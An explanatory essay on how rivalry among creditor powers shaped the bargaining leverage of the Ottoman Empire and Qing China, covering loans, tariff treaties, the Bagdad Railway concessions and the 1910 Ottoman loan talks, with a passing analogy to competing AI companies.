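# Rivalry Among Creditor Powers and the Leverage of Debtors, from the Ottoman Empire and Qing China to Competing AI Systems

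## How having several lenders can help or hurt a borrowing state

A creditor power is a strong state whose banks, backed by its diplomats, lend to a weaker one. Between about 1875 and 1914, Britain, France and Germany were creditor powers to the Ottoman Empire, which ruled Turkey, much of the Middle East and part of the Balkans, and to China under the Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912. Russia, Japan and the United States joined them in China at various times. Both borrowers were debtor states, meaning that they were formally independent but depended on foreign loans.

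A debtor state with several lenders could sometimes get better terms by setting them against each other. At other times the lenders agreed on terms among themselves and then presented them to the debtor. Both outcomes are also possible for African governments that can borrow from either the World Bank or China and, more speculatively, for people who depend on competing AI companies or on AI systems that might compete with each other.

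Whether having several lenders helps or hurts a borrowing state depends on its leverage, its ability to get better terms because the other side loses something if no deal is made. Judging that leverage requires knowing what the lenders supplied, what they wanted in return, and which of the debtor's decisions needed a foreign signature.

### Loans, pledges and concessions

In the 1850s, a government that wanted foreign money sold bonds through a banking house in London or Paris. The government owed and paid interest on each bond's face value, but investors paid the issue price, which bankers gave as a percentage of the face value. Murat Birdal's chapter *Ottoman Borrowing in the Pre-OPDA Period* describes the first official Ottoman foreign loan, raised in 1854 to pay for the Crimean War. The bonds had a total face value of £3 million, an issue price of 80 and an interest rate of 6 percent.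 For each £100 of face value, an investor paid £80 and received £6 a year, a return of 7.5 percent. The government took on £3 million of debt for at most £2.4 million in cash. Birdal puts the effective rate at 7.9 percent, which would fit if the government kept about £76 of each £80.

The banking house bought the bonds from the government at a contract price, sold them to the public at a higher issue price, and kept the difference in return for the risk that they would not sell. Many Ottoman contracts also had an option clause, under which the house bought part of the issue outright and could sell the rest at a price it chose, while the government's receipts stayed fixed. This carried some risk for the house, but it nearly always made a profit.

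Until the 1850s the Ottoman government borrowed from the Galata Bankers, a small circle of Istanbul financiers who usually charged between 12 and 18 percent for advances of a year or two. Foreign loans were cheaper, and in 1850 the statesman Reşid Paşa tried to break the bankers' monopoly by signing one for 55 million francs. He lost office soon afterward. The government cancelled the contract and declined to borrow abroad for four years because it feared that foreign creditors would eventually bring foreign intervention.

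In 1855 Britain and France, by then wartime allies, guaranteed an Ottoman loan of £5 million on condition that the money went to the Crimean War. The loan paid 4 percent and sold at 102.6, above its face value. The historian Blaisdell, whom Birdal quotes, thought that the guarantee had brought in "the most conservative bankers" and that the price reflected their competition. The Ottomans gained from this competition, but the lenders were relying on a British and French promise to pay, and no other Ottoman loan of the period got such good terms.

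Without a guarantee, lenders wanted the state to pledge a revenue, such as a tax or customs income, as security. For both war loans the government pledged the tribute that Egypt owed the sultan, which Egypt's ruler paid straight into the Bank of England. The 1855 loan also took the customs of Izmir and Syria, and later loans took the sheep tax, the tobacco revenue, the copper mines and various tithes. Courts could rarely make a sovereign hand over what it had pledged, so a pledge helped lenders largely by giving them a particular stream of money to watch. By the late 1860s the government had already pledged its best revenues to earlier lenders, so new ones asked for more interest. On the loans of 1870 and 1874 the government received less than half of the debt it took on, and effective rates rose to around 11.5 percent.

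Lenders could also ask for control conditions, loan terms that give foreigners a say over a state's spending, taxes or officials. It could be hard to tell such a condition from a voluntary reform. In 1874, when even the Galata Bankers would not lend at 25 percent, the Ottoman government itself set up a commission to approve its budget. It gave ten of the thirteen seats to leading Istanbul bankers, hoping that investors would trust the figures.

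Besides interest and control, creditor powers wanted concessions. A concession was a right that a government granted to a foreign company to build or run something, such as a railway, mine or port. The historian Cyrus Veeser (2013), in *A Forgotten Instrument of Global Capitalism*, describes how cash-poor governments added monopoly rights and special privileges to attract capital, and he judges concessions a "third best" option for the elites who granted them. In 1863, for example, an Anglo-French group received the concession for the Ottoman state bank, the Imperial Ottoman Bank. The bank got the sole right to issue banknotes, which amounted to an interest-free loan from the public, plus a commission and an annual fee for handling the state's debts. The government expected cheaper short-term credit and a better reception in London and Paris. It borrowed more easily for a while, though still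 at 8.5 to 9 percent. The concession also put British and French financiers, who might otherwise have bid against each other, into one bank.

### Treaty limits on customs duties

A state that has run out of revenues to pledge normally raises a tax. Customs duties suited lenders well, since traders paid them in cash at a few ports. But neither the Ottoman Empire nor Qing China could raise its duties freely, because both had promised other states not to.

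The Ottoman Empire made its promises in the capitulations, treaties that gave foreigners legal and commercial privileges on Ottoman soil. Sultans first granted them voluntarily to encourage trade. From 1673 the duty on imports and exports was 3 percent. The Baltalimanı treaty of 1838 raised import duty to 5 percent but abolished state trading monopolies, and it let foreigners pay 3 percent on goods in transit while local merchants paid 8. Import duty rose to 8 percent in 1861 and stayed there until the powers allowed 11 percent in 1907. Except on real estate, foreign residents paid no direct tax unless their own governments agreed.

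Some of the sharpest complaints came from the creditors' side. Adam Block represented British and Belgian bondholders on the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, through which foreign creditors collected pledged revenues after 1881. According to Birdal, Block wrote that the treaties deprived the state of "the legitimate means of raising money". Higher duties would have made his bondholders safer, but exporters protected by the same governments would have paid those duties. A creditor power could therefore want two incompatible things from its debtor, and the debtor's chances depended partly on which one the creditor's diplomats put first.

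The treaties also weakened the empire's bargaining position. France and Italy charged high duties on Turkish wine, but their traders already paid low Ottoman duties, so the government had little to offer in exchange for a reduction.

After Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, the emperor agreed in the *Treaty of Nanking* of 1842 to establish "a fair and regular Tariff" at the ports he was opening to British merchants. MIT Visualizing Cultures lists a fixed and generally low tariff among the core provisions of the treaty system that followed, along with extraterritoriality, which exempted foreigners from Chinese law, and the most-favored-nation privilege, which guaranteed each nation any rights that other foreigners later extracted.

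The most-favored-nation privilege made the tariff very hard to change. In a treaty of October 1903, published by the State Department, the United States agreed that China could add a surtax that would raise its import duty from 5 to 12.5 percent. In return, China would abolish likin, a tax on goods moving through the interior. The next article, however, guaranteed that Americans would never pay higher duties than citizens of the most favored nation. If Britain refused the surtax, for example, both British and American goods would still be taxed at 5 percent. A single refusal was therefore enough to keep the old rate for everybody. The negotiators understood this and wrote that the bargain would start only after "the Powers having treaties with China" had accepted it.

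Britain had made its own agreement about likin in 1902. Some twenty years later, the powers at the Washington Conference signed a treaty that still only promised steps to "prepare the way" for carrying out that agreement (FCDO, 1925). Another article of the treaty left it to a conference of the powers to authorize a surtax, "for such purposes and subject to such conditions as it may determine" (copy at the National Library of New Zealand).

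### Rival offers and required consents

Suppose a loan is worth 100 to a debtor state, and the burden of its conditions (interest, pledges, concessions, foreign controllers) can be measured on the same scale. If only a French bank is willing to lend, it can demand conditions with a burden of almost 100. The debtor signs because it is still slightly better off with the loan than without it.

Now suppose a German bank offers the same sum on conditions that reduce the loan's value to the debtor by 40. This raises the debtor's outside option, the best deal it can get if talks with the French bank fail, from 0 to 60. The French bank can no longer demand more than about 40, because at 50 the debtor would be better off with the German loan. The debtor need not actually borrow from the German bank, as long as the French bank believes it could. Even if the French bank would settle for 20, it can hold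 out for nearly 40 unless the German bank also lowers its demands, so the debtor gains most when both lenders are eager to lend.

Delay and earlier pledges can reduce the advantage of having a second lender. If the German bank needs six months to raise the money, and the delay costs the debtor 30, the German offer is worth 30 to the debtor instead of 60, and the French bank can ask for 70. The effect is similar if the debtor has already pledged its best revenue to the French bank and the German bank charges more to lend without that security.

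The banks can also agree that only one of them will make an offer, in which case the outside option falls back to 0 and the demand rises back toward 100. The foreign banks that lent to China before 1914 formed a consortium, a group of banks that agree to lend jointly and not to undercut one another. Such agreements are hard to maintain. If the agreed demand is 90 and the banks share the business, either could secretly offer 80 and take all of it, and so could an outsider. A pact therefore lasts longer when governments refuse to support a bank that breaks it, or when cheating would put at risk a power's sphere of influence, a region of the weaker state where the other powers accept its first claim.

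The discussion so far concerns rival offers, which come from lenders who can replace one another, so the debtor needs to accept only one. Required consents are permissions that a debtor needs from several powers at once, so any one of them can block its plan. Suppose that a rise in customs duties is worth 100 to the debtor, and that three powers must approve it and each asks for favors costing 40. The favors would cost 120 in total, more than the rise is worth, so the debtor drops the plan. Yet none of the three powers asked for more than the German bank did in the loan example, where 40 was the good offer.

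| Situation | Cost of what the powers ask | What the debtor keeps out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One willing lender | Almost 100 | Almost nothing |
| Two lenders, one of whom accepts 40 | About 40 | About 60 |
| The two lenders combine | Back toward 100 | Little |
| Three required consents at 40 each | 120 | Nothing, because the plan fails |
| The same three powers bargain as one | Below 100, perhaps 90 | Perhaps 10 |

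The last line differs from the others. Three powers that bargain separately can together demand more than the debtor will pay, in which case none of them gets anything. If they act together, they can see that 120 is too much. So coordination among the powers, which badly hurts the debtor when it wants a loan, may help it when it wants a permission. An extra lender improves the debtor's position, while an extra power with a veto worsens it.

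A bank that holds out for too much loses the business to its competitor, but a power that withholds its consent usually keeps what it already has, such as a low duty on its exports, and can wait for years.

In practice, a borrowing state could have a willing lender and still need another party's consent. In 1860 the Ottoman government found a French banker, Jules Mirès, who was ready to float a loan, but the French government refused to allow dealing in the bonds on the Paris exchange and the loan failed, as Birdal recounts. Similarly, a debtor that needs a higher tax to secure a new loan can have three bankers competing for the contract and still get no money because a fourth party has not approved the tax.

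### Hirschman on the difficulty of switching

*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the best-known account of this sort of dependence. Its main case is Nazi Germany's hold over its smaller neighbors in southeastern Europe. Hirschman reasoned that because both sides gain from trade, a state's power to stop trading with another gives it influence. How much influence depends on what the partner would lose and how hard it would be for the partner to replace the trade, either by turning to other countries or by doing without. Germany might take half of a small country's exports while depending on that country for one or two percent of its own imports. Germany could easily find other suppliers, but the small country, whose farmers had planted for the German market and whose exporters would lobby to keep it, could not easily find other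 buyers.

Hirschman called this the influence effect and distinguished it from a supply effect. Barry Eichengreen, in a column on interest.co.nz, explains the supply effect: a country uses trade to stockpile resources and steer business toward reliable partners, so it is less exposed to foreign pressure. He adds that international financial markets were inactive when Hirschman wrote and have since become a major arena for such contests. Debaere (2025), in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade and the New Geoeconomics*, also returns to Hirschman's theory to understand how governments use economic strength to influence foreigners they do not control.

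The argument applies to loans with one adjustment. A country that stops buying wheat gives up only future purchases, but a bank that has already lent has its own money at stake. If it refuses a new loan that the debtor needs to service the old one, it may cause a default on the bonds it sold. A debtor cannot easily leave its old lenders, because they hold its pledges, but they cannot easily stop lending to it either, so a debtor deep in arrears can have more leverage than its finances suggest.

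Hirschman's reasoning suggests that a weak state can protect itself by spreading its business among many partners. This is good advice for dealing with lenders, since China could borrow in Berlin if lenders in London asked too much. It does not help with a treaty tariff, because China had no other set of treaty powers to turn to.

Three questions need answering about any debtor that faced several powers. The first is whether it could switch lenders, which required another lender able to supply the money in time and something left to offer as security. The second is whose consent it needed, both for the loan and for the taxes that would pay for it. The third is whether the lenders could combine, which depended on whether they had an agreement, whether they could punish a bank that broke it, and whether anyone outside it was willing to lend.

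## Abdulhamid II and his European lenders and railway builders, 1875–1908

Abdulhamid II became sultan in 1876, less than a year after the Ottoman government began to default on its foreign debt. He ruled in person until July 1908, when the Young Turks, a reform movement with strong support in the army, made him share power with a parliament. He has a reputation for keeping the empire alive by balancing the European powers, giving each a stake to protect without letting any of them dominate. He did best when he was granting something that several powers wanted, such as a railway concession, and much worse when he needed their permission to raise a tax.

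### The default of 1875

Competition among lenders had not won the empire good terms before the default. Blaisdell's chapter *Increasing Ottoman Indebtedness* describes the many credit companies that opened in Istanbul between 1865 and 1875 to lend to the government. When one of them, the Crédit Général Ottoman, put 20,000 shares on sale in 1869, investors ordered 957,000, and in 1873 it announced a dividend of nearly 27 percent. Yet the government's foreign loans were issued at an average of about 58 percent of face value, before the underwriters took another 6 or 7 percent.

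Part of the explanation is that the government could rarely do without the next loan. It was often borrowing to pay interest on earlier loans, and would default if no bank lent in time. Lenders competed by pressuring ministers as well as by offering better prices. Blaisdell repeats a story that Mr. Palmer, of the London firm Dent, Palmer and Company, brought down a grand vizier (the sultan's chief minister) who did not think the treasury needed another loan, and that the next grand vizier took the loan.

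In 1874 the Ottoman government expected to collect about £22 million and owed £12 million in interest and repayments. In October 1875 it announced that it would pay only half of the interest in cash, and in 1876 it stopped paying. By then it owed nearly £252 million in nominal terms, about eleven years' revenue, according to *The economic policy of the Ottoman Empire (1876-1922)* (Ecchia, 2010). It could not switch to a new lender because the depression that began in 1873 had cut off European capital.

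### The settlement of 1881

The default also gave the government some leverage, because bondholders who refused a reduction were receiving nothing. It was less clear who would bargain for the bondholders. Blaisdell calls them "hopelessly disorganized" in the years before the default, and British and French officials usually regarded a bad foreign investment as the investor's own loss.

In about 1860 the French ambassador proposed that the powers jointly guarantee an Ottoman loan and that their agents take over the empire's finances. Prussia objected that the guarantors would end up either paying the debt themselves or coercing the empire, and the plan was dropped. The powers revived the idea in 1878 at the Congress of Berlin, which settled the empire's lost war with Russia. They recommended a financial commission whose members their governments would name. Abdulhamid instead invited the bondholders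 to send delegates, and in December 1881 he issued the agreed terms as the Decree of Muharrem, named after the Islamic month.

Abdulhamid probably had several reasons to prefer private creditors. Bondholders wanted money, but their governments also wanted territory, low tariffs and influence over his ministers, and an official commission could have used the debt to press for any of these. Russia, to which the empire owed a war indemnity, might have claimed a seat on it. He also had the example of Egypt, which was nominally part of his empire. British and French officials had taken charge of Egypt's finances, and in 1879 their governments pressed him into deposing its ruler, who had tried to get rid of the officials.

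Ecchia reports that the settlement cut the nominal debt by almost half, which would have left a little over £126 million. In exchange, the bondholders received the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, a separate treasury with a council of seven. France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy and the Ottoman side each had one delegate. British and Dutch bondholders shared a sixth, and the seventh came from the Imperial Ottoman Bank, which held some of the bonds.

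The council directly collected the revenues from salt, stamps, spirits and fish, the silk tithe of certain districts, and the tribute of several provinces. In 1883 it handed the tobacco revenue to a foreign company, the Régie, in return for a fixed annual payment and a share of the profits.

Once the bondholders had combined, the sultan lost the freedom that divided creditors had given his predecessors. Blaisdell observes that a weak government pressed by several embassies at once can usually set them against each other and do much as it likes. That tactic did not work well against a council whose members all wanted the same coupons paid. Banks could still compete to make new loans, but investors wanted each one secured on revenues that the council collected. The government therefore gave up more of its income whenever it borrowed, and by 1914 the council controlled roughly a third of state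 revenue.

The arrangement had advantages for the empire, because the bondholders would be paid more reliably if the empire grew richer. Earle's *Turkey, the Great Powers, and the Bagdad Railway* (1923) gives the example of silk. The council paid for the planting of more than sixty million mulberry trees, the silk crop increased more than tenfold between 1890 and 1910, and the tithe on it rose too. For the same reason, the council recommended that the sultan set aside revenues to subsidize railways.

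### The Anatolian Railway

Abdulhamid wanted a trunk line from the Bosporus to the Persian Gulf so that he could move troops, collect taxes and draft soldiers in Arab and Kurdish provinces that often ignored his officials. In 1888 British and French companies owned every railway in Ottoman Asia, and he approached the British first. His ministry offered the lessees of a short line outside Istanbul a subsidy to extend it to Angora (now Ankara) and eventually to Bagdad, but they could not raise the money. Vincent Caillard, the British chairman of the Debt Administration, then tried and failed to form an Anglo-American syndicate.

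The German offer came from Alfred von Kaulla, a Stuttgart banker who was in Istanbul to sell rifles to the army. He and Georg von Siemens of the Deutsche Bank formed a syndicate, which received the concession for a railway to Angora in October 1888 and became the Anatolian Railway Company. There had been no bidding war, and the sultan's alternative was to go without the line.

Abdulhamid subsidized the Anatolian railway with a kilometric guarantee. The government promised the company at least 15,000 francs a year (about £600) in revenue for each kilometer. If traffic brought in only 9,000 francs, the Debt Administration would pay the missing 6,000 out of taxes from districts along the line. In 1893 the company received a branch of 444 kilometers to Konia on the same terms, so the branch could cost the treasury up to 6.7 million francs a year. Such a guarantee gives a company little reason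 to look for traffic, because each franc it earns below the minimum replaces a franc of subsidy. Earle found that the German managers nevertheless built up the business, and after 1913 the Anatolian lines needed no more payments.

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, offered the sultan little. In September 1888 he told the Deutsche Bank that the embassy would support its application, but that investors carried the risk alone and could not count on protection from the German Empire. A year later he assured the tsar that he could not oblige Germans "to fight Russia for the future of Bagdad".

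Abdulhamid meanwhile kept the other powers interested. In 1888 he allowed the British and French companies near Izmir to extend their lines. In 1893, when he granted the Konia branch, he also gave French companies a new line from Damascus to Aleppo and a 252-kilometer extension that would meet the German railway. The French ambassador had lobbied hard for these concessions, and contemporaries called them "compensatory". Balancing was expensive because a favor to one power led another to demand one too, and the treasury subsidized both.

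### The bids of 1898–99

The line was originally going to continue to Bagdad through Angora and Armenia. Russia objected that this would let the Ottoman army mass troops quickly on the Russian frontier. Its envoy in Istanbul threatened to collect more than 57 million francs in arrears on the war indemnity unless the sultan changed the route, and Abdulhamid moved it south to start from Konia. In the Black Sea Agreement of 1900, he also promised to grant railway concessions in northern Anatolia and Armenia only to Russians or to companies that the tsar approved. Russia had no money to build there, but it had used the unpaid debt to gain a veto over who could, and the region became its sphere of influence for railways.

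The sultan seemed to have several rival offers for the southern route. Count Vladimir Kapnist, the brother of a Russian ambassador, led an Austro-Russian group that proposed a line from the Syrian coast to the Persian Gulf. The British and German ambassadors encouraged Abdulhamid to resist the proposal. The Russian finance minister, Sergei Witte, also opposed it because he wanted Russian capital for railways at home. By the spring of 1899, Kapnist had made no further progress.

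A French group with strong support in Istanbul planned to extend the existing Syrian railways, so the Deutsche Bank negotiated with it. The bankers reached an agreement on May 6, 1899. The Deutsche Bank and the Imperial Ottoman Bank, representing French interests, would each take 40 percent of the future Bagdad company and offer 20 percent to Ottoman investors. The French withdrew their own plan, the two groups ended a price war between their Anatolian railways, and both promised to seek their governments' support for the German application.

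If rival offers strengthen a debtor, the merger should have hurt the sultan, because it turned two bidders into one. He may still have wanted it. In June 1899 the Anatolian company's general manager wrote to him that the company was seeking understandings with the other railways, as he wished, to avoid any opposition. Abdulhamid needed a builder, but he also needed the French government not to obstruct the project. The merger left him without a competing price but secured French consent, at least for a few years.

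That left Ernest Rechnitzer, a banker who led a British group. He proposed a railway from Alexandretta, on the Mediterranean, to Bagdad and the Gulf, and he won the support of the British ambassador, the sultan's brother-in-law and the Ministry of Public Works. He also gave Abdulhamid a watch inlaid with a map of the route in precious stones. In October 1899 Britain went to war with the Boer republics in South Africa, and the bid collapsed.

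Rechnitzer later told Earle that the German emperor had come to London and persuaded the British government to drop him. Earle adds that there may have been other causes, since a London financial newspaper had suggested in August that the bid was short of money and more Austrian than British. On November 27, 1899, the sultan announced that the concession would go to the Deutsche Bank.

### Why Abdulhamid preferred the Germans

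The German route suited him better than the others because it started in Anatolia, where most of his Turkish subjects lived, and connected it to Syria and Mesopotamia. The rival lines ran from Mediterranean ports down the Euphrates valley. They would have been cheaper to build and might have earned money sooner, but foreign warships could have commanded both ends, and the lines would have developed the Arab provinces without tying them to the capital. Rechnitzer's prospectus promised investors that his railway would place two important ports "under British control", which was what the sultan feared.

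Abdulhamid also had political reasons to prefer Germany. Britain had occupied Egypt in 1882 and was extending its influence in the Persian Gulf. France had taken Tunis and claimed a right to protect Catholics in Ottoman lands. Russia wanted Istanbul. Germany had never taken Ottoman territory. Abdulhamid also claimed religious authority, as caliph, over Muslims everywhere. This worried Britain, which ruled more than sixty million of them in India, and France, which ruled Algeria and Tunis. Germany had almost no Muslim subjects and could encourage him at little risk.

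Emperor William II, who dismissed Bismarck in 1890, was keen on closer ties with the sultan. He visited Istanbul in 1889 and again in 1898, after the massacres of Armenians had made the sultan an outcast in much of Europe. German officers had been training the Ottoman army since 1883, though the Ottomans had first asked France to restore its earlier mission and turned to Germany after France refused.

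Earle thinks that the route, the Anatolian company's good record and Germany's lack of territorial claims were enough to decide the matter, and he rejects the idea that the emperor's flattery or his ambassador's skill did so. His explanation is persuasive, although Germany looked harmless partly because it had arrived late and was far away.

### The terms of 1903

Abdulhamid chose the builder before he settled the price. His ministers negotiated with the Anatolian company for more than two years after the announcement, by which time no serious rival remained. The final convention of March 5, 1903 created a separate Bagdad Railway Company and committed the government to two payments.

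The first payment covered construction. For each kilometer, the government gave the company Ottoman bonds with a face value of 275,000 francs at 4 percent interest, which cost the treasury 11,000 francs a year. The second payment covered operation. The government guaranteed the company gross receipts of 4,500 francs a year per kilometer and made up any shortfall. If receipts were higher, the government kept everything between 4,500 and 10,000 francs and 60 percent of anything above that.

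Rechnitzer had asked for guaranteed receipts of 15,000 francs per kilometer, with the government covering any shortfall only out of growth in the tithes of provinces along the line. If the tithes fell short, he would have no further claim. Earle thought that Rechnitzer's offer would probably have cost the empire more in the long run because of its high guarantee, but the figures he gives do not support this. With receipts of 4,500 francs per kilometer, the German terms would have cost the treasury 11,000 francs and Rechnitzer's at most 10,500. With receipts of 10,000 francs, the German terms would have cost 5,500 and Rechnitzer's at most 5,000. The German terms would have been cheaper only if receipts had passed about 19,000 francs, far more than the line ever earned before 1914.

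The bankers profited from the first section, which ran 200 kilometers from Konia to Bulgurlu. They bought the government's bonds at 81.5 percent of face value and sold them at 86.4 percent. Including savings on construction, they reportedly made about 6 million francs before any trains ran. Some of this money paid for surveys and bribes. Djavid Bey, a later Ottoman finance minister, estimated the bribes at almost £100,000.

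Earle's table of receipts lists the payments under the operating guarantee but omits the much larger cost of the bonds. The last column here adds that cost, at 11,000 francs per kilometer.

| Year | Kilometers open | Receipts per kilometer (francs) | Operating guarantee (francs) | Yearly cost of bonds (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 200 | 1,369 | Treasury paid 624,000 | About 2.2 million |
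| 1908 | 200 | 1,840 | Treasury paid 529,000 | About 2.2 million |
| 1910 | 200 | 2,571 | Treasury paid 381,000 | About 2.2 million |
| 1914 | 887 | 8,178 | Company paid 2.9 million | About 9.8 million |

Even in 1914, when wartime traffic swelled receipts, the railway still cost the treasury almost 7 million francs.

The other conditions were more favorable to Abdulhamid. The company was Ottoman, subject to Ottoman courts and required to write to ministries in Turkish. The army could requisition its trains. The route crossed the Amanus mountains through expensive tunnels instead of following the coast, where enemy ships could have shelled it. The company could not open the profitable stretch from Bagdad to Basra until it had connected Bagdad with Konia. A secret appendix barred it from settling foreign colonists along the line. After ninety-nine years the whole railway would pass to the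 state free of debt.

The convention exempted the company from taxes and customs duties and let it work mines within twenty kilometers of the track. The sultan had used his limited leverage to keep control of the railway rather than to lower its price.

Abdulhamid could also build without foreign lenders, though on a smaller scale. In 1900 he appealed to Muslims around the world to pay for a railway from Damascus to Medina and Mecca. Donations and a 10 percent levy on officials' salaries eventually raised almost $15 million. Soldiers and peasants did most of the work, and trains reached Medina in 1908.

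### Paris, the debt consolidation and the customs duties

The bankers' 1899 agreement did not bind their governments for long. In 1902 the French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, defended French participation in the railway and defeated a hostile motion by 398 votes to 72. But French newspapers kept up their attacks, and in October 1903 the government excluded Bagdad Railway bonds from the Paris stock exchange. The same year, British, French and German bankers agreed to share the company equally, but the British government and press then turned against the plan. Many opponents thought the railway would strengthen Germany. This left Abdulhamid with a willing lender that had less access to the two largest pools of capital in Europe.

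The French had a financial reason to be careful. Earle gives an estimate that in 1903 they held three-fifths of the Ottoman public debt, worth about 1.5 billion francs. That year the Ottoman government, with French financiers taking the lead, consolidated the bonds left over from the 1881 settlement into a single new issue. Under the new arrangement, the treasury received three-quarters of whatever the Debt Administration collected above a fixed sum.

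French bondholders wanted the pledged revenues to remain reserved for the old debt, while the Deutsche Bank needed spare revenue to back new railway bonds. The sultan gave the French group its debt consolidation and gave the Deutsche Bank the Bagdad concession and, as part of the bargain, the business of floating a separate Ottoman loan of about $10 million. The Germans later benefited from the consolidation too, when the government used its share of the surplus revenue to guarantee the railway bonds of 1908.

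The railway stalled anyway after its first section opened in October 1904. The Taurus mountains lay ahead, and the treasury could not afford another bond issue unless it raised import duties. The government had asked the powers in 1903 to let it raise the duties from 8 to 11 percent, but they did not agree until 1906.

They also decided where the money went. According to Ecchia, a quarter went to the Debt Administration to pay off debt, and the powers required the government to spend the rest on reforms they were demanding in Macedonia. The sultan had a willing lender throughout, but he did not authorize another 840 kilometers of the railway until June 1908, five years after the concession. The revolution followed a month later, and the powers did not settle their quarrel over the line until the agreements of 1910–1914.

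### Oil rights

Abdulhamid was more guarded with oil. In 1888 the Civil List, the office that managed the sultan's own income and property, took over Mesopotamia's oil wells as a monopoly. Local Arabs were already working some of them on a small scale, but transport was so poor that nobody expected the oil to compete with Russian or American supplies. In 1901 a German technical commission called the region a "lake of petroleum" and urged its development to break the grip of Standard Oil, an American company.

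Three years later the Deutsche Bank got the right to survey the fields, with a one-year option to sign a contract for working them. The option lapsed, and Earle did not know why. Soon afterward Colby Chester, an American admiral, became interested in the fields.

The bank's mining rights along the railway may have covered some of the same ground, but it evidently did not think they were enough, since it sought a separate option. Selling a short option was cautious because it left the sultan free to hear other offers after a year, whereas a railway concession tied the empire to one company for ninety-nine years. However, undeveloped fields could bring in little revenue.

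### Territory and revenue under Abdulhamid

The strongest evidence for Abdulhamid's balancing policy is that he lost much less territory in the twenty years after the first German concession, in 1888, than in the years before it. In 1878 Serbia, Romania and Montenegro became independent, Austria-Hungary occupied Bosnia, Russia took districts in eastern Anatolia, and Britain took over the administration of Cyprus. France occupied Tunis in 1881, and Britain occupied Egypt in 1882. During those years the empire was bankrupt or had only just settled with its creditors, and no power had much money at stake in a new Ottoman venture. After the concession, he still had to accept an autonomous Crete in 1898.

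It is hard to say how much of this was Abdulhamid's doing. Earle writes that only jealousy over who would inherit the empire restrained the powers from destroying it. They would have been jealous of one another under a less skillful sultan too. Russia, the most dangerous neighbor, was busy in East Asia, lost a war to Japan in 1904–05 and faced a revolution at home. The railway concessions probably gave German bankers, and through them the German government, a reason to want the empire intact. French bondholders had a similar reason.

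The record on revenue is mixed. According to Ecchia's figures, total state revenue almost doubled between the early 1880s and 1913–14, and debt payments fell from nearly 60 percent of spending in 1874–75 to almost 30 percent on the eve of the First World War. But much of that fall came from the settlement of 1881, which Abdulhamid won by bargaining with creditors who were acting together. Under his successors, a foreign-run council came to collect a third of the state's revenue.

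The railways brought in some money. In the districts that the Anatolian lines served, the tithe rose by 94 percent between 1889 and 1908, which Earle credits to the railway. But Ecchia reports that tithes rose by 69 percent across the empire between 1887–88 and 1910–11, so much of the increase would probably have come anyway.

German friendship also had limits, as Bismarck had made clear at the start. In October 1908, three months after the revolution, Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, which it had occupied for thirty years but still formally belonged to the sultan. Germany supported its ally Austria-Hungary.

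## The Ottoman loan of 1910 and the division of railways among the powers, 1910–1914

The Young Turks who took power in 1908 did not share Abdulhamid's preference for Germany. Many of them had studied in Paris, and they thought of the German emperor as Abdulhamid's friend. They put a British admiral in charge of the navy and made a French officer inspector-general of the gendarmerie. When the new parliament met, the deputy for Bagdad proposed repudiating the Bagdad Railway contract. Djavid Bey, soon to be finance minister, disliked the contract too, but he argued for keeping it because the country needed foreigners to trust it.

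He was right about that. The budget deficit rose from almost 5.5 million Ottoman pounds (£T) in 1909 to nearly 9.7 million in 1910. An Ottoman pound was worth about nine-tenths of a British pound. In May 1910 the government began to look for a loan of about £T10 million. Newspapers across Europe followed the talks for six months. In *İkinci Meşrutiyet Döneminde İstikraz Politikası Üzerine Bir Basın Tartışması*, Karabulut and Bayrakdar (2017) reconstruct the talks from the Ottoman and British press.

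### The French conditions

Djavid first approached the Imperial Ottoman Bank, which French shareholders controlled and which had made both of the new government's earlier loans. Abdulhamid's ministers had pledged particular revenues to secure their loans, but Djavid hoped to borrow on the state's general credit. He had to give this up and offered the customs revenue of Istanbul as security.

The bank wanted more than a pledge, so it drew up a plan with Laurent, a French adviser who was helping to reorganize Ottoman finances. Its branches would receive the state's revenues in the provinces and make all the payments that local officials ordered, but the bank would not have to pay anything beyond what the budget allowed. Supporters denied that the plan gave foreigners control. They said it would only keep the accounts in order and hold the government to its own budget, and that most of the staff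 would be Ottoman subjects.

Hüseyin Cahid, who edited the pro-government newspaper *Tanin*, replied by considering a case in which a ministry ordered a payment that was not in the budget. If the bank paid, the arrangement would do nothing to protect French investors. If it refused, a foreign bank would be controlling Ottoman spending.

French investors had reason to worry. The cabinet could add spending to the budget without parliament's approval, which Karabulut and Bayrakdar count among the causes of the deficits. The Paris newspaper *Le Siècle* reported that some revenues pledged for an earlier loan had fallen by two-thirds in a year after Ottoman officials took over collecting them. When Djavid rejected the plan, the bank asked for a guarantee from the creditors' council, the Ottoman Public Debt Administration. The 1909 loan had not needed such a guarantee, and Djavid refused this request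 too.

Djavid then found another lender in Paris, where two French banks competed for the business. On August 8 he signed a contract with a group led by the Crédit Mobilier for £T11 million at 4 percent, with £T6 million due in October and the rest the following year. The Istanbul customs again served as security, and the bankers did not ask to supervise anything, so the Ottoman government got the terms it wanted.

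However, the French government could keep foreign bonds off the Paris exchange, as it had done with the Bagdad Railway bonds in 1903. Djavid had not asked for its permission before signing. The government refused to admit the bonds unless its conditions were met, and by October these went well beyond finance. It wanted a French official to examine the papers that went before the Court of Accounts, which audited state spending for parliament, and to oversee the court's work. It wanted another Frenchman to become director-general of public accounts, and French firms to receive orders at least equal to those that the Ottomans placed in other countries with the loan money. Other conditions concerned the border between French-ruled Tunisia and Ottoman Tripoli, and the legal status of Tunisians and Algerians living in the empire.

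The demand for orders followed from recent Ottoman purchases of German warships, which French ministers did not want to finance. They also worried that the empire would join Germany's alliance, and their Russian allies did not want French money to pay for a stronger Ottoman fleet in the Black Sea. Hüseyin Cahid noticed that French newspapers complained of Ottoman extravagance only when the empire bought German guns.

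Each side blamed the other for the deadlock. *Le Temps* wrote that the Ottomans had suggested appointing the two officials, which Hüseyin Cahid denied. The Ottoman government's financial adviser in Paris, Calouste Gulbenkian, apparently thought the terms acceptable, so French ministers may have had some reason to expect a deal. But even Istanbul newspapers critical of Djavid concluded that the conditions violated the constitution, and the cabinet rejected them in late October.

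### Cassel's withdrawal

Until September, Djavid seemed to have a second option in London. Ernest Cassel, a British financier, had helped found the National Bank of Turkey in 1909 with the British Foreign Office's approval. According to Hüseyin Cahid, Cassel's interest in that year's loan had frightened the Imperial Ottoman Bank into offering better terms than London could match. His bid seems to have helped the borrower even though he did not win the business.

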